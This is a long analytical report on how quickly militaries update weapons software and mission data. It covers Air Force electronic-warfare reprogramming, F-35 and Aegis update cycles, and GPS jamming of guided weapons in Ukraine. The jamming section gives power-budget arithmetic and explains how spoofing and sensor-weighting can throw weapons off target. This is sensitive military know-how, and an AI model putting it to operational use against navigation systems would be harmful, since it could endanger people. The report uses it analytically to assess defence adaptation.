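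Koslov's goal, which he called a "moonshot", was to send out an update within three hours of American pilots detecting a new threat anywhere in the world. In that time a frontline unit would have to send its recordings to the wing, where analysts and AI tools would work out a response. Engineers would then produce files in the formats that different aircraft need and transmit them to units across the world. The three hours do not include loading the files onto the aircraft. Koslov meant the goal only for the most dangerous threats, since the wing looks after more than 70 systems.

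Koslov expected the recordings to amount to terabytes of data and said that no existing link could bring them back from the front fast enough. Sending one terabyte in an hour requires a sustained rate of about 2.2 gigabits per second, and an enemy would presumably try to jam the link. The engineers could instead work closer to the aircraft. Koslov rejected that idea because he did not want to scatter scarce experts across Pacific islands, but Fenner was reconsidering it by September 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming* (2024).

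Some of the time saved would come from shorter review. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a wartime procedure that one of the wing's squadrons tried in several exercises, ending with Red Flag 23-1. Its core is a risk matrix, which the squadron uses to tell commanders how risky a quickly produced file is. The commander then has to weigh a possible error in the new file against flying with the old one.

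Fenner told DefenseScoop that three hours was not fast enough. He declined to set another number because people who met it might think they had done enough. That may be sensible management, but it leaves outsiders with no target for checking the wing's progress.

### What the wing has achieved

The most detailed result comes from a Red Flag air-combat exercise that Koslov described in 2023. A unit of older fighters met a simulated threat that was missing from its mission data and "lost" several aircraft. Intelligence staff sent recordings to Eglin, and the wing returned a new file in time for the unit's next mission. But the unit did not know it had an update, so it flew the next day with the old file and "lost" aircraft again. It then loaded the new file, and the threat did not defeat it the following day.

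The wing had a fix ready within about a day, but the unit did not load it for about another day, making the first-unit time about two days. Koslov blamed the delay on the unit's unfamiliarity with the process, which more training could correct. This was an exercise, however, and the Air Force presumably found its own simulated threat easier to analyse than a radar that an enemy had kept hidden.

The wing later held its first internal exercise to test how fast it could work. Aronson's *Rapid Raven 24-1* reports that the exercise began with an emergency request for new mission data on a complex transmitter. The planners chose threats in several frequency bands so that most of the wing's systems would need new files at once. Koslov said that the wing had to do its job in less than three hours to beat China. Participants recorded how long each step took. Fenner said afterwards that "we can go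 pretty fast", but the wing did not publish the times.

By September 2025 the wing had halved the time for reprogramming waveforms "in some cases", according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). A waveform here is the signal that a system transmits to disrupt an enemy's electronics, so reprogramming one is related to updating a list of radars but is not the same job. Fenner gave no starting figure, so the new time could be hours or months. The manual that Osan's wing reissued in March 2026 still has the 24-hour emergency goal of 2021. There is no published case in which the Spectrum Warfare Wing met the three-hour goal.

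### Sending the file to an aircraft in flight

The Red Flag unit lost a day because nobody loaded the file on the ground. Sending mission data to aircraft in flight, as was done with the F-16 in 2021, could avoid that step. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the file came from a laboratory at Hill, in Utah, through a satellite radio that much of the F-16 fleet already had. Engineers had to write special software for the cockpit's central display unit, which processed the file.

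This result covers only delivery and installation. The test did not measure how long it takes to notice an unfamiliar radar or write an entry for it. Air Force Reserve Command describes the pilot's recognition of the new threat as "near real-time" but gives no exact time. The next planned step was high-speed internet in the cockpit, so that pilots could use data from a classified cloud. In regular use, someone would also have to decide whether an aircraft already on a mission should switch to a new file. On the ground, a commander makes that decision and can first ask what the change does.

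### Ukraine's F-16s

In 2024 Ukraine was about to receive F-16s from Denmark and the Netherlands, and their electronic-warfare equipment needed mission data suited to Russian radars. The U.S. Air Force's 68th Electronic Warfare Squadron, part of the 350th wing, took on the job even though U.S. aircraft did not carry that equipment. The Air Force has not named the system. TWZ noted that some of the first jets had Danish-made pylons that contain missile-warning sensors and can also carry jammers and decoy dispensers.

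The squadron's director said the team managed to "figure out the system in two weeks" and then went abroad to develop a file with a partner. Aronson describes the same order of events in *Dominate the spectrum*. The engineers first used data from Denmark and Norway to learn how the equipment worked and how to reprogram it. Some then travelled to a partner country's laboratory, where they developed and tested the file with allied colleagues.

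The two weeks therefore covered only learning the system, not writing the file, testing it, sending it to Ukraine or loading it onto the jets. Those steps came afterwards, so the fix time must have been longer than two weeks, but neither Aronson nor TWZ says by how much. The two weeks also excluded collecting the signals of Russian radars, much of which intelligence agencies had presumably done long before.

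The case resembles the Patriot changes of August 1990, when engineers also worked towards a delivery date before the weapon had faced the enemy. It shows that specialists can learn an unfamiliar system quickly if its owners share their data. It is a poor guide to how long a second update would take, because the engineers would not have to learn the system again.

Ukraine was becoming an official customer of the squadron, which planned to update the data again using Ukrainian feedback from combat. Feedback from foreign customers usually comes from training. TWZ expected the United States and its allies to benefit from the same information. The wing has not published dates for these later files, so the time between updates cannot be calculated. The director had modest expectations for them, saying that one F-16 with a reprogrammed pod might win "a pocket of air superiority" for a moment.

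### Why F-35 mission data takes months

The F-35 has the most demanding mission data of these aircraft. Its file labels radars and also controls how the sensors search and how the aircraft combines what they detect. The laboratory at Eglin began writing files for a new version of the F-35's software in the summer of 2017, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a fiscal year 2017 report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). The office expected the first fully verified set to take 12 to 15 months, with sets for other parts of the world following about every three months. With three more regions, the last set would arrive 21 to 24 months after the start.

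These months cover building a complete set for a new program, a much larger job than adding one radar to an existing set. The nearest official evidence on the smaller job is an urgent reprogramming exercise in 2016. The laboratory recorded twice as many hours as the Air Force standard for a mature system, which the test office said older aircraft routinely met. The office did not publish either figure in hours, but the comparison suggests that the most modern aircraft took longer to update than older ones.

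Much of the delay came from the laboratory's equipment. To test a file, engineers play imitation radar signals into the F-35's sensors and check how the aircraft identifies them. A 2014 study for the F-35 programme office concluded that each of the laboratory's two test lines needed 16 to 20 channels of high-quality signals to imitate a dense air defence. The Pentagon had budgeted $45 million for upgrades in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, but the programme office failed to start the contracts. The lines did not go from three channels to eight until 2019, according to DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2020. A file that works against a few radars at a time may fail when dozens transmit at once, and the laboratory could not fully test for that.

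The software tools were also slow. During the 2016 exercise, engineers had no quick way to find ambiguities, the overlaps between entries that could make the aircraft confuse one radar with another. New tools arrived in 2018 and helped somewhat. The laboratory also has to make a separate set of files for each region and support several generations of F-35 computers and electronic-warfare equipment, which adds to the work. When the manufacturer began delivering F-35s with the new hardware in September 2017, they had to fly with an early set of mission data that the laboratory had only partly tested.

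There are signs of improvement since then. In late 2024, Air & Space Forces Magazine cited a Navy press release saying that the squadron that runs the laboratory had "cut days off our timeline" for Marine Corps F-35s and halved the production time. If both statements describe the same timeline, the new production time must be a matter of days, far less than several months. But the release may refer to updating an existing file, so the two figures can't be treated as a before and after.

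### Why data is faster to change than the program

When the Air Force changes only the data, it avoids having to update the F-35's main program. *F-35 Lightning II*, the fiscal year 2025 report from the test office DOT&E, compares the three latest versions of that program for F-35s that have the older type of computer.

| Version | Test builds planned | Test builds needed | First test flight | Release to units | Months between |
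|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | August 2020 | September 2021 | 13 |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | April 2021 | May 2022 | 13 |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | December 2021 | None by September 2025 | More than 45 |

The months in the table start at the first test flight, so they leave out the time spent writing the code before then. After that flight, much of the time goes into extra builds. In fiscal year 2025 testers filed 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. Because one program links the F-35's radar, weapons and displays, engineers may have to retest almost everything after a change.

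Updating the mission data replaces a file that the program reads, but doesn't change the program itself. A bad entry can make the aircraft mislabel a radar or respond incorrectly, which may be fatal, but engineers know where to look for the error. They can play the relevant signals into the equipment and see whether it identifies them. If the new file is worse, technicians can reload the old one.

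The U.S. Air Force also requires less when only the mission data changes. It does not count such a change as a modification of the aircraft, so nobody has to submit a modification proposal. A headquarters can usually authorise the change with a message, while a new program needs a formal technical order. Engineers always check that a new program works with technicians' loading and test equipment before releasing it, but they send out emergency mission data first and check it afterwards. The Air Force can also speed up a program change in an emergency, but the program managers must then issue the technical order alongside the usual messages.

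This faster route works only when the existing program can already process the new data. If an enemy radar differs in a feature that the receiver does not measure, no new entry will help, and the reprogramming centre has to pass the problem to the engineers who maintain the program. The 2021 F-16 test also depended on a program change, because engineers had to rewrite the display unit's software before the aircraft could accept a file in flight.

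## Aegis warships in the Red Sea and the war on Iran

An American destroyer, like the F-35, is hard to update quickly because one large program links its radar, weapons and displays. The US Navy has usually replaced that program in big versions several years apart. In October 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, began a long campaign of missile and drone attacks around the Red Sea, and the Navy started sending small software changes to destroyers already on deployment. Officials most often quote a figure of 48 hours from this campaign, which is how long analysts on shore took to send advice back to a ship. New code took longer, and the Navy has said much less about it.

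### What Aegis does and why it changes slowly

The Aegis combat system detects, tracks and attacks threats in the air, on the surface and under water. According to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, it includes a ship's radars, sonar, electronic-warfare equipment, guns and missile launchers. When the radar picks up an incoming missile, the software combines successive echoes into a track, an estimate of where the missile is and where it is heading. The crew uses the track to judge what the object is, and the system uses it to aim a gun or guide an interceptor.

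This close connection between sensors and weapons makes Aegis effective but hard to alter. In *More Than Just DevOps*, Biehn and Juster (2024), two Navy programme officials, told a software conference that Aegis had run directly on custom computers for 50 years. New software therefore tended to require new hardware. To upgrade a destroyer, the Navy put it in dry dock, cut holes in its side and replaced the computers before loading the new software. This took one to two years and cost more than $100 million.

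RAND's *Assessing Aegis Program Transition to an Open-Architecture Model* describes a plan to separate software upgrades from computer upgrades. The Navy would issue new software every four years and new computers on their own four-year cycle, and each ship would get every other upgrade. Even so, Biehn said that after his organisation delivered a version, it might get some feedback and send out an update five years later.

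### From a shootdown to advice in 48 hours

On 19 October 2023 the destroyer Carney shot down three cruise missiles launched from Yemen. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who commands the Navy's centre for surface-warfare tactics, told Defense News that the centre then set up a round-the-clock watch to support ships in the region. When the attacks became less frequent, the centre moved to weekly meetings with crews and commanders.

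After an engagement, the ship sends a "storyboard", the crew's account of what happened, along with recordings from its radars and combat system. The centre's experts at Dahlgren, Virginia, study them with Navy engineers, a Johns Hopkins laboratory and Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis. They send urgent advice to the crew at once. Meanwhile, the engineers look for problems they could fix in the software, and the centre builds the engagement into exercises for ships about to deploy.

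At first, much of the delay came from moving the recordings. McLane (2025), the vice admiral in charge of the Navy's surface forces, said in *Status of the Force Address as delivered* that a ship once had to be in port so that someone could remove the tapes and ship them to Dahlgren. Now the ship transmits the data after the battle. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American campaign group, quotes him as saying that it took about 40 days to retrieve and analyse the data from the first Red Sea engagement. By January 2025, this took 48 hours, "plus a few more" for final checks.

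Five months earlier, another officer, Captain Joseph Baggett, had said that getting the data off a ship and returning feedback might once have taken 55 days and could now take 72 hours, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Red Sea experience is changing warfare education* (2024). His numbers may differ because the two men counted different steps, or because the Navy got faster in between. In both accounts, the time fell by a factor of about twenty.

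The destroyer Mason sent about five terabytes of data during its deployment. Sending one terabyte in a day takes a link of about 93 megabits per second, a small fraction of what the Air Force's three-hour goal for aircraft might require. Some of the work remained manual, and the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Reflections on the USS Eisenhower Strike Group's Red Sea Deployment* called for secure ways to extract data remotely from ships and aircraft to reduce it.

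Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that the Navy used this loop 55 times in 15 months, which is about once every eight days. The Houthis attacked US warships 170 times over the same period, so analysts either skipped many attacks or handled several together. The 55 uses cover advice on tactics as well as software, so they are not a count of software releases.

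### Tactics, radar settings and code

Reports on the Red Sea often describe ships as "updated" without specifying whether the update changed the crew's tactics, the radar's settings or the code.

Crews can change tactics without a technician. McLane said ships increasingly used guns, aircraft and electronic countermeasures against simpler threats, and gave the example of the destroyer O'Kane, which used its 5-inch gun to defend a merchant convoy from drones. Crews also learn from each other. After the destroyer Spruance fought off three anti-ship ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and seven drones in November 2024, its war diary was posted on a site that every tactician in the fleet can read.

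Radar settings matter because the Red Sea's atmosphere makes it one of the hardest places in the world to use radar, according to Marks. He said crews might look for the speeds of Houthi weapons instead of those expected from Chinese or Russian ones. A radar that ignores everything slower than a certain speed keeps birds and waves off the screen, but it may also hide a slow drone. The crew can lower the limit and accept more false tracks.

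Such adjustments can take hours or less. Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025) reports that the destroyer Stockdale used analysis from shore to adjust its radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before it sailed into danger. This is the fastest well-described response of the campaign. It involved no new code, but it depended on a working link to San Diego. Sam Tangredi, a professor at the US Naval War College, warned in the same article that a good captain has to know what to do when the technology fails.

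Code changes were rarer. By August 2024, ten months into the campaign, the Navy had delivered three urgent software updates to ships in the Red Sea, according to Biehn and Juster. If the 55 uses of the loop were spread evenly, analysts had used it about 37 times by then, or roughly a dozen times for each urgent update. Marks would not say what the new code did, except that some of it helped against drones and that it had shown "a significant increase in capability".

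It is hard to tell how much the new code contributed to the ships' survival. Marks thought that existing tactics were sound and needed only marginal changes, and the ships also had new settings and better-prepared crews. Some of the new code was for systems other than Aegis. The public broadcaster WHRO reported in early 2024 that Navy programmers at Dam Neck, Virginia, were constantly updating defensive weapons such as the Phalanx gun for ships including the carrier Eisenhower, which does not use Aegis. WHRO did not report how long those updates took.

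### How a small change skips the queue

A process called Speed to Capability, which predates the war by several years, allowed Aegis software to change between major versions. Lockheed Martin's *Common is Anything But Boring* (2016) describes how it worked when new versions came every four years. A joint team from the company and the Navy started from a problem reported by the fleet, tried solutions and took one from concept to integration within six months. The team kept each change to about 5,000 to 15,000 lines of code, compared with millions for a larger update.

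The time saved is mainly time spent waiting for the next version, which averages two years when new versions come every four years. Under Speed to Capability, the Navy can send a correction to the ships that need it, then include it in the next version so that the fleet does not end up running many incompatible variants.

Engineers still test whether a correction works with everything else. In a final integration review, they put the changed code into the complete program and confirm that performance has improved. A small change makes this easier because it has fewer places where a new fault could start.

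For the Red Sea, the Navy added a trial of Aegis software changes on the Abraham Lincoln carrier strike group, an aircraft carrier and its escorts, before sending the changes to ships in the Middle East. The trial resembled a canary release, in which a company gives new commercial software to a few users first, with the advantage that the strike group was not under attack. The group was also preparing for the same region, in an exercise modelled on recent Houthi attacks.

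A newer method is to test code on the ship that will use it. A "virtual twin" is a copy of Aegis that runs on a separate, ordinary computer and receives live data from the ship's sensors. The new version runs on the twin while the old one controls the weapons. If the new version performs well, the crew can switch to it once they have permission. The destroyer Winston S. Churchill went further and began operating with a virtualised Aegis as its main system in July 2023, according to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, which expected six more ships to follow in 2024. Nobody has published how many ships used twins in the Red Sea, so it is unclear whether the twins sped up any of the three urgent updates.

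### How long the code took

The best official figure comes from Captain Matt Erdner, who ran the missile-defence side of Aegis. He told Aviation Week (2024) that his team had developed fixes and sent them to the fleet in two weeks to three months. He did not say what event those times were measured from. If they were measured from the engagement, the two-week fix was possible only because retrieving and analysing the data no longer took about 40 days, as it had at first.

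Lockheed Martin made a bolder claim in its sponsored article *Three hard lessons about speed from the Red Sea*. It said that its joint team with the Navy went from "a mission need" to a certified update in operation in "a matter of days". This is nominally a first-unit time, but it comes from a seller, which didn't name the update or give the number of days. The Navy may also have declared the need well after a crew first noticed the problem. The claim may describe Erdner's fastest case, since two weeks is also a matter of days. In *Aegis Leads the Way* (2024), the company had said its process was helping to cut the time for updates "from months to days, and eventually hours", so hours were a future goal.

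According to the same company article, analysis began in late 2023 and destroyers in the Red Sea received improvements in early 2024. If "early" means January to March, the improvements arrived between two and a half and five and a half months after Carney's first engagement. That is about as long as Erdner's slower cases, or longer, although engineers may not have noticed the relevant problems on the first day.

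McLane dated a marked escalation to late January 2024, about three months after the first engagement, when the Houthis began using anti-ship ballistic missiles and drones that roamed assigned areas. A software fix that took three months could therefore have arrived just as the Houthis were replacing the attacks it was meant to counter.

Connecting a new weapon took longer than correcting existing code. Juster described a project to link three types of cheaper anti-drone missile to an older destroyer through a virtual twin. The project began in February 2024 and reached a test at sea in August, with deployment planned for November. But in January 2025 McLane said only that he expected several new anti-drone systems to deploy "soon", so at least part of the plan seems to have been delayed.

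A year later McLane described a change more relevant to questions about autonomy, one that expanded the kinds of target an existing missile could attack. In *"Status of the Force" speech as delivered*, McLane said the Navy was using "software changes alone" to give the Longbow Hellfire missile a role against targets in the air. The Army's attack helicopters carry this missile mainly to destroy armoured vehicles. McLane did not say how long the work took.

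### Few ships, with crews and data links

The US Navy had few ships to update, whereas an army may have to update thousands of drones. Only 26 American ships had operated within range of Houthi weapons by January 2025, and 35 by the end of the fighting, with far fewer there at any one time. Each destroyer has a data link and a trained crew. Lockheed Martin says that crews installed the over-the-air updates themselves, so technicians did not have to visit every ship.

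An update should therefore reach the whole fleet in the region only slightly later than it reaches the first ship, although the Navy has not published either time. Only one of the three urgent updates Biehn described was sent over the air, as phone updates are. People carried the other two to the ships by hand.

Most of the Aegis fleet may get a software fix long after every ship in the Red Sea has it. Erdner said that fixes went first to deployed ships and then into the versions meant for the wider fleet. Ships in the wider fleet run many variants. DOT&E lists six planned releases within one family of Aegis software, and the newest destroyers use another family. A shared library of source code helps engineers reuse a correction, but they still have to check it on each variant.

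### The war on Iran

By the time of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, the Navy had made the Red Sea loop permanent. In April, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the Navy was sending improvements to deployed ships faster than before, citing Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who headed the office responsible for ships' combat systems. Dickinson credited automated testing and virtualised systems, which let his staff judge more quickly whether an update was ready.

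As in the Red Sea reports, he did not separate software changes from tactical ones, referring only to adjustments to "software or tactics". His main example, defence against drones, went from identifying a gap to experiments and then to deployment on ships already under way. He gave no times, so it cannot be compared with the two weeks to three months of 2024. *As Funding Increases, How Can the Navy and Its Partners Work Together?* (Uhland, 2026) reports that he said at the same conference that the Navy would have to take more risk and use data to measure that risk.

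Later statements are no more exact. Two Navy Department leaders wrote in Breaking Defense's *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software* that over-the-air updates now reach radar, sonar and weapons on ships at sea. They said programmes report how long they take to deliver and certify an update, but the Navy has not released those figures. In a January 2026 speech, McLane described fielding improvements "in hours, not years" as a model the Navy was still moving towards.

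In May 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced the first version of Aegis built for the Integrated Combat System, the Navy's planned common software for its surface ships. The company said in the announcement, reprinted by I-Connect007, that this delivery starts a six-month cycle of updates and certifications. Updates would then come eight times as often as under the old four-year cycle, but one delivery is not enough to tell whether the company will keep to that schedule. A finished correction would still wait three months on average for the next version, so urgent fixes would still need a separate route.

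Independent testing has not sped up to match. In its report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged one recent Aegis version "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability, and found continuing problems with software stability in the displays and the older main radar. A March 2025 test on the cruiser Chosin ended early because the ship had mechanical and electrical faults. Testing of Baseline 10, the version for the newest destroyers, will run until fiscal year 2028, although the Navy received the first ship with it in June 2023.

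The Navy has not waited for these results before fighting. Fabey reports in *As upgraded DDG conducts combat against Iran, Pentagon calls for more testing* that the destroyer Pinckney, the first to receive a major upgrade that includes a new radar, took part in combat against Iran in March 2026. If Lockheed Martin keeps to its six-month cycle, four more versions of the common software will have followed the May 2026 version by the time the testers finish evaluating Baseline 10.

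## Satellite-guided weapons under jamming: American shells and bombs, Russian Gerans

Engineers trying to correct a guided shell have to start from where it landed, because the shell destroys itself and leaves no recordings like those a destroyer's crew can send to analysts on shore. This was a handicap in Ukraine, where Russian jamming began to throw American shells, bombs and rockets off target within months of their arrival. The Excalibur shell reportedly lost most of its accuracy in six weeks, but that figure is not the time an update takes. Russia had to protect its own Geran attack drones from Ukrainian jamming, and analysts have used wreckage to date the changes it made. Many of the fixes on both sides required new parts, either alongside new code or instead of it.

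### How jamming and spoofing defeat satellite guidance

A satellite receiver works out its position from the signals of at least four satellites. GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 km up, and their signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* compares them with the output of the R-330Zh Zhitel, a 10-kilowatt Russian army jammer with a range of up to 30 km. Signal power is measured in dBm, and each increase of 10 dB means ten times the power. A GPS signal arrives at about −127 dBm. The Zhitel transmits at 70 dBm and its signal loses 123 to 126 dB over 30 km, so it arrives at −53 to −56 dBm. At that distance the jamming is at least 71 dB stronger than the GPS signal, or more than twelve million times as powerful, and its power quadruples each time the distance to the jammer halves.

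Encryption offers only limited protection. American military receivers accept only signals that carry the right code, so they should ignore a Zhitel's noise, but they still have to pick the real signal out of it. An electronic-warfare specialist told RUSI that a powerful enough jamming signal can prevent this. The specialist also thought Russia could spoof an encrypted signal by capturing it and retransmitting a stronger, subtly altered copy, which would make the weapon miscalculate its position.

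Without satellites, most of these weapons fall back on inertial guidance. Sensors measure every acceleration and turn, and the computer adds them up from a known starting point. According to US Air Force figures, half the bombs fitted with JDAM, a tail kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, should land within 5 metres of the target with GPS and within 30 metres without it. Kyiv Post points out that the 30-metre figure holds only for flights of up to 100 seconds after the aircraft gives the bomb an accurate position. If the sensors misread acceleration by a constant amount, the error in position grows with the square of the time, so 30 metres after 100 seconds becomes 120 metres after 200.

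Software sets how much weight each sensor gets in calculating the weapon's position. Suppose the satellite receiver reports that a bomb has jumped 300 metres to the left in one second, but the inertial sensors measured no sideways acceleration. Good software discards the satellite position and continues with inertial guidance. A false position that drifts slowly is harder to detect. If the software rejects satellite data too readily, the weapon loses accuracy unnecessarily, but if it accepts the data too readily, the weapon follows the false signal. Engineers can adjust this balance with new code, but they cannot use code to make the inertial sensors more accurate or recover a satellite signal that the receiver never picked up.

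To keep navigating by satellite under jamming, a weapon needs a better antenna. A controlled reception pattern antenna has several elements, and the receiver can combine their signals to block the directions that jamming comes from while still picking up satellites elsewhere in the sky. An antenna with four elements can block three jammers, and one with eight can block seven. The defender can respond by placing more jammers around the target. Designers can also add a seeker that finds the target by itself, or a second way to navigate. Britain's Storm Shadow missile, for instance, compares the ground below with a stored map.

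### Excalibur's six weeks

Excalibur is a 155 mm artillery shell that steers by GPS. In written testimony to the US Congress, *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, Patt (2024) put its success rate at 70% when Ukraine first used it and 6% six weeks later. Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, credited the figures to Jack Watling of RUSI. But at the hearing he said the fall took "a matter of a few months", according to Defense One (2024). He also wrote that a Ukrainian radio lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming, but said about three weeks when he spoke.

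Other accounts also suggest a timescale of months. The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments in 2024, and Kyiv Post summarised a New York Times article that drew on a report about nearly 3,000 shells.

| Account | Early hit rate | Later hit rate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt, in writing | 70% | 6% | 6 weeks |
| Patt, at the hearing | 70% | 6% | "A few months" |
| Assessments seen by The Washington Post | Over 50% | Under 10% | Several months of 2023 |
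| New York Times figures in Kyiv Post | 55% | 6% | January to August 2023 |

The last two rows may describe the same Ukrainian research, so they should not count as two confirmations. The starting hit rate is particularly uncertain. The New York Times also reported that the cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. At $100,000 a shell, Defense One's upper price, that would mean one shell in 3 hit at the start and one in 19 at the end. One in 19 is about 5%, close to the other accounts, but one in 3 is well below 55%.

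The six-week and seven-month figures could both be right. A battery might lose its accuracy within weeks of a jammer arriving opposite it, while average accuracy across the report's three fronts fell more slowly. One artillery commander said his unit had given up on Excalibur in early 2023.

Jamming may not explain the whole fall in effectiveness. Kyiv Post noted that wrong target coordinates or heights also cause misses. The Ukrainian assessment cautioned that gunners fired far fewer shells towards the end and that nobody observed where many of them landed. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS.

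All of these figures measure how long the Russian countermeasure took, not how long an American update took. Patt offered Excalibur as a case of good weapons held back by software that was too hard to adapt, but he described no attempt to update the software and no code that would have restored the shell's accuracy. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that they had reported the problem and that the United States then simply stopped supplying the shells, around November 2023. Gunners had mostly stopped using them by then, partly because each one needed time-consuming calculations and programming.

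Some manufacturers wrote software patches for shells, according to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, which gives no dates and does not say which shells. The better-documented remedies are hardware. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems introduces gun-hardened GPS receiver for artillery, missiles and unmanned systems* describes a jam-resistant receiver built to survive being fired from a gun. The U.S. Army added anti-jam protection to a version of its Precision Guidance Kit, which makes conventional shells more accurate. The most ambitious design is an Excalibur with its own seeker, which must also survive being fired. That seeker was still going through design tests in late 2025, more than two years after the low of August 2023, according to Molinelli (2025), *EXCALIBUR HTK variant passes key seeker test*.

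### Bombs and rockets that did get fixes

Of the American responses, the one for JDAM bombs has the clearest dates. Ukraine began using the bombs in February 2023, and their success rate dropped within weeks, according to the assessments seen by The Washington Post. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved systems in May, less than four months after the bombs' first use and perhaps two or three months after Ukrainians noticed the problem. Russia then increased its jamming, and hit rates fell to a low in July, though the rate was above 60% for much of the year.

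The newspaper calls the American fix a "patch" in one place and improved guidance systems in another, so it may have involved software, hardware or both. The published rates are too coarse to show how much of the lost accuracy the fix restored.

Misses ranged from about 20 metres to 1.2 km. Inertial guidance working normally is expected to miss by 30 metres, which would explain the smaller figure but not the larger one. Spoofing or a bad starting position could cause a 1.2 km miss. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute pointed to the starting position in Defense One's *Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says*. Ukraine's Soviet-built jets could not pass navigation data to the bombs, whereas F-16s could. A Pentagon official quoted in RNT Foundation's *GPS jamming defeating US weapons in Ukraine* also blamed Ukrainian forces for failing to equip some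 bombs correctly. New jamming-resistant code would not have fixed either problem.

There is firm evidence of software changes for GMLRS, the guided rockets that HIMARS launchers fire, but little about their timing. Marquardt, Bertrand and Cohen, in *Russia’s jamming of US-provided rocket systems complicates Ukraine’s war effort*, reported for CNN in May 2023 that the United States had updated the software of the rockets and the launcher's targeting system. A senior Pentagon official described "constant tweaking" and said the latest updates had come that week. One drone pilot had first seen serious jamming of HIMARS in November 2022, but CNN did not report which problem each update addressed or how long it took to develop. Updates may have come out often while each fix took months.

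Russia answered these changes by altering its jamming, and the United States had to respond again. Defense One's *Russia is jamming US precision weapons in Ukraine, US general says* repeats this sequence from CNN, so the two count as one report. In the Defense One article, Lieutenant General Antonio Aguto, who led American military aid to Ukraine, said adversaries could counter a new weapon within weeks or months. A defence official told The Washington Post, without giving examples, that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes provided solutions within hours or days.

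CNN's sources also said there were only limited ways to modify HIMARS and its rockets. The United States therefore helped Ukraine find and destroy the jammers. Ukrainian crews sometimes sent drones against known jammers before firing, and in January 2024 their commanders asked for old unguided cluster rockets, which jamming does not affect.

Accounts of the result conflict. One senior Ukrainian officer said that HIMARS became "completely ineffective" in the second year of the war. But The Washington Post also reported that Kyiv still considered the rockets effective, although jamming could make them miss by 15 metres or more. An error of that size can make a rocket miss a pontoon bridge.

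The later American fix for HIMARS launchers is a new receiver with a seven-element antenna, according to budget text in HigherGov's *HIMARS Modifications*. Marine Corps Times' *US allies rush to refit their big guns with GPS protections* (2025) reports that the US Army bought 376 of these kits in about two years and planned to buy another 284 between 2025 and 2029, some of them for an older launcher. Some European owners had begun shipping their launchers to the United States, where technicians take them apart to install the kit. The kit protects the launcher, which has to know its own position and give the rocket satellite data before firing, but it does not protect the rocket from jammers near the target.

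Another approach is to target the jammer itself. In 2024 the US Air Force ordered seekers that steer JDAM-ER, the winged version of the bomb, towards a GPS jammer. TWZ's *JDAM-ER Winged Bombs With Seekers That Home In On GPS Jammers* notes that even the threat of such a bomb may make crews switch their jammers off. The manufacturer could build on earlier work, because the Air Force had tested small bombs with home-on-jam seekers in December 2020. Even so, the contract came more than a year after jamming first affected Ukraine's JDAMs. Defense Daily's *Contract Award* gives an expected completion date of 1 October 2025, about two and a half years after the bombs' accuracy first dropped.

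Evidence that the fixes still worked in 2026 is mostly indirect. Jennings's *Ukraine conflict* (2026) reported that the United States approved the sale of 1,532 more JDAM tail kits to Ukraine in May 2026. The sale suggests that Ukraine still found the bomb useful, but does not show how often it hit its targets. *ER GMLRS/GMLRS AW*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), found too little data to judge the newer, longer-range GMLRS rocket and told the Army to stop letting terrain shield the rockets during electronic-warfare test shots. The Army did not plan to finish operational testing until the summer of 2026.

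### One bomb, two launch methods

A weapon that fails under jamming may also have problems unrelated to its navigation software. One example is the Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb, or GLSDB, which joins an existing glide bomb, the GBU-39, to an old rocket motor. Ukraine was reportedly using it by February 2024. That April, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, William LaPlante, said that a weapon experts identified as the GLSDB had failed for several reasons, including jamming, tactics and logistics.

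Yet nearly 90% of the GBU-39s that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets, according to the assessments seen by The Washington Post. The documents attributed this to the bomb's small size, which makes it harder to detect and intercept. But the ground-launched version (GLSDB) carries the same bomb, so size cannot explain why it did worse. TWZ's *Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb Headed To Ukraine For Its Second Try* suggests that range is a better explanation, because the GLSDB flies almost twice as far and a loss of GPS has longer to affect its course. A rocket launch also puts more stress on the weapon than release from an aircraft.

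Boeing, one of the two manufacturers, spoke in 2024 of "spiral capability improvements", which Defense One explained as an iterative software process. As of May, the company needed several months to make the corrections, according to Militarnyi's *Not Just HIMARS*. The upgraded bomb was ready in March 2025, about eleven months after LaPlante's remarks. Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025) reports that the work included reinforcing connections inside the weapon and that testers had fired 19 of the bombs in the preceding weeks. The upgrade may also have included new code, but the reinforcement required physical changes that could not be delivered over the air.

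Eleven months is a rough estimate of the fix time, because engineers probably knew of the failures before LaPlante spoke. Delivery should have added little time, since a stockpile was already in Europe and Reuters' sources expected the bombs to return to combat within days. Reuters gave no hit rate for the 19 test shots.

### What the wreckage of Gerans shows

The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, a long-range drone that flies into its target. Ukrainians have collected many wrecks, and CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* uses them to date changes in the drone's equipment. The record is most complete for the satellite antennas.

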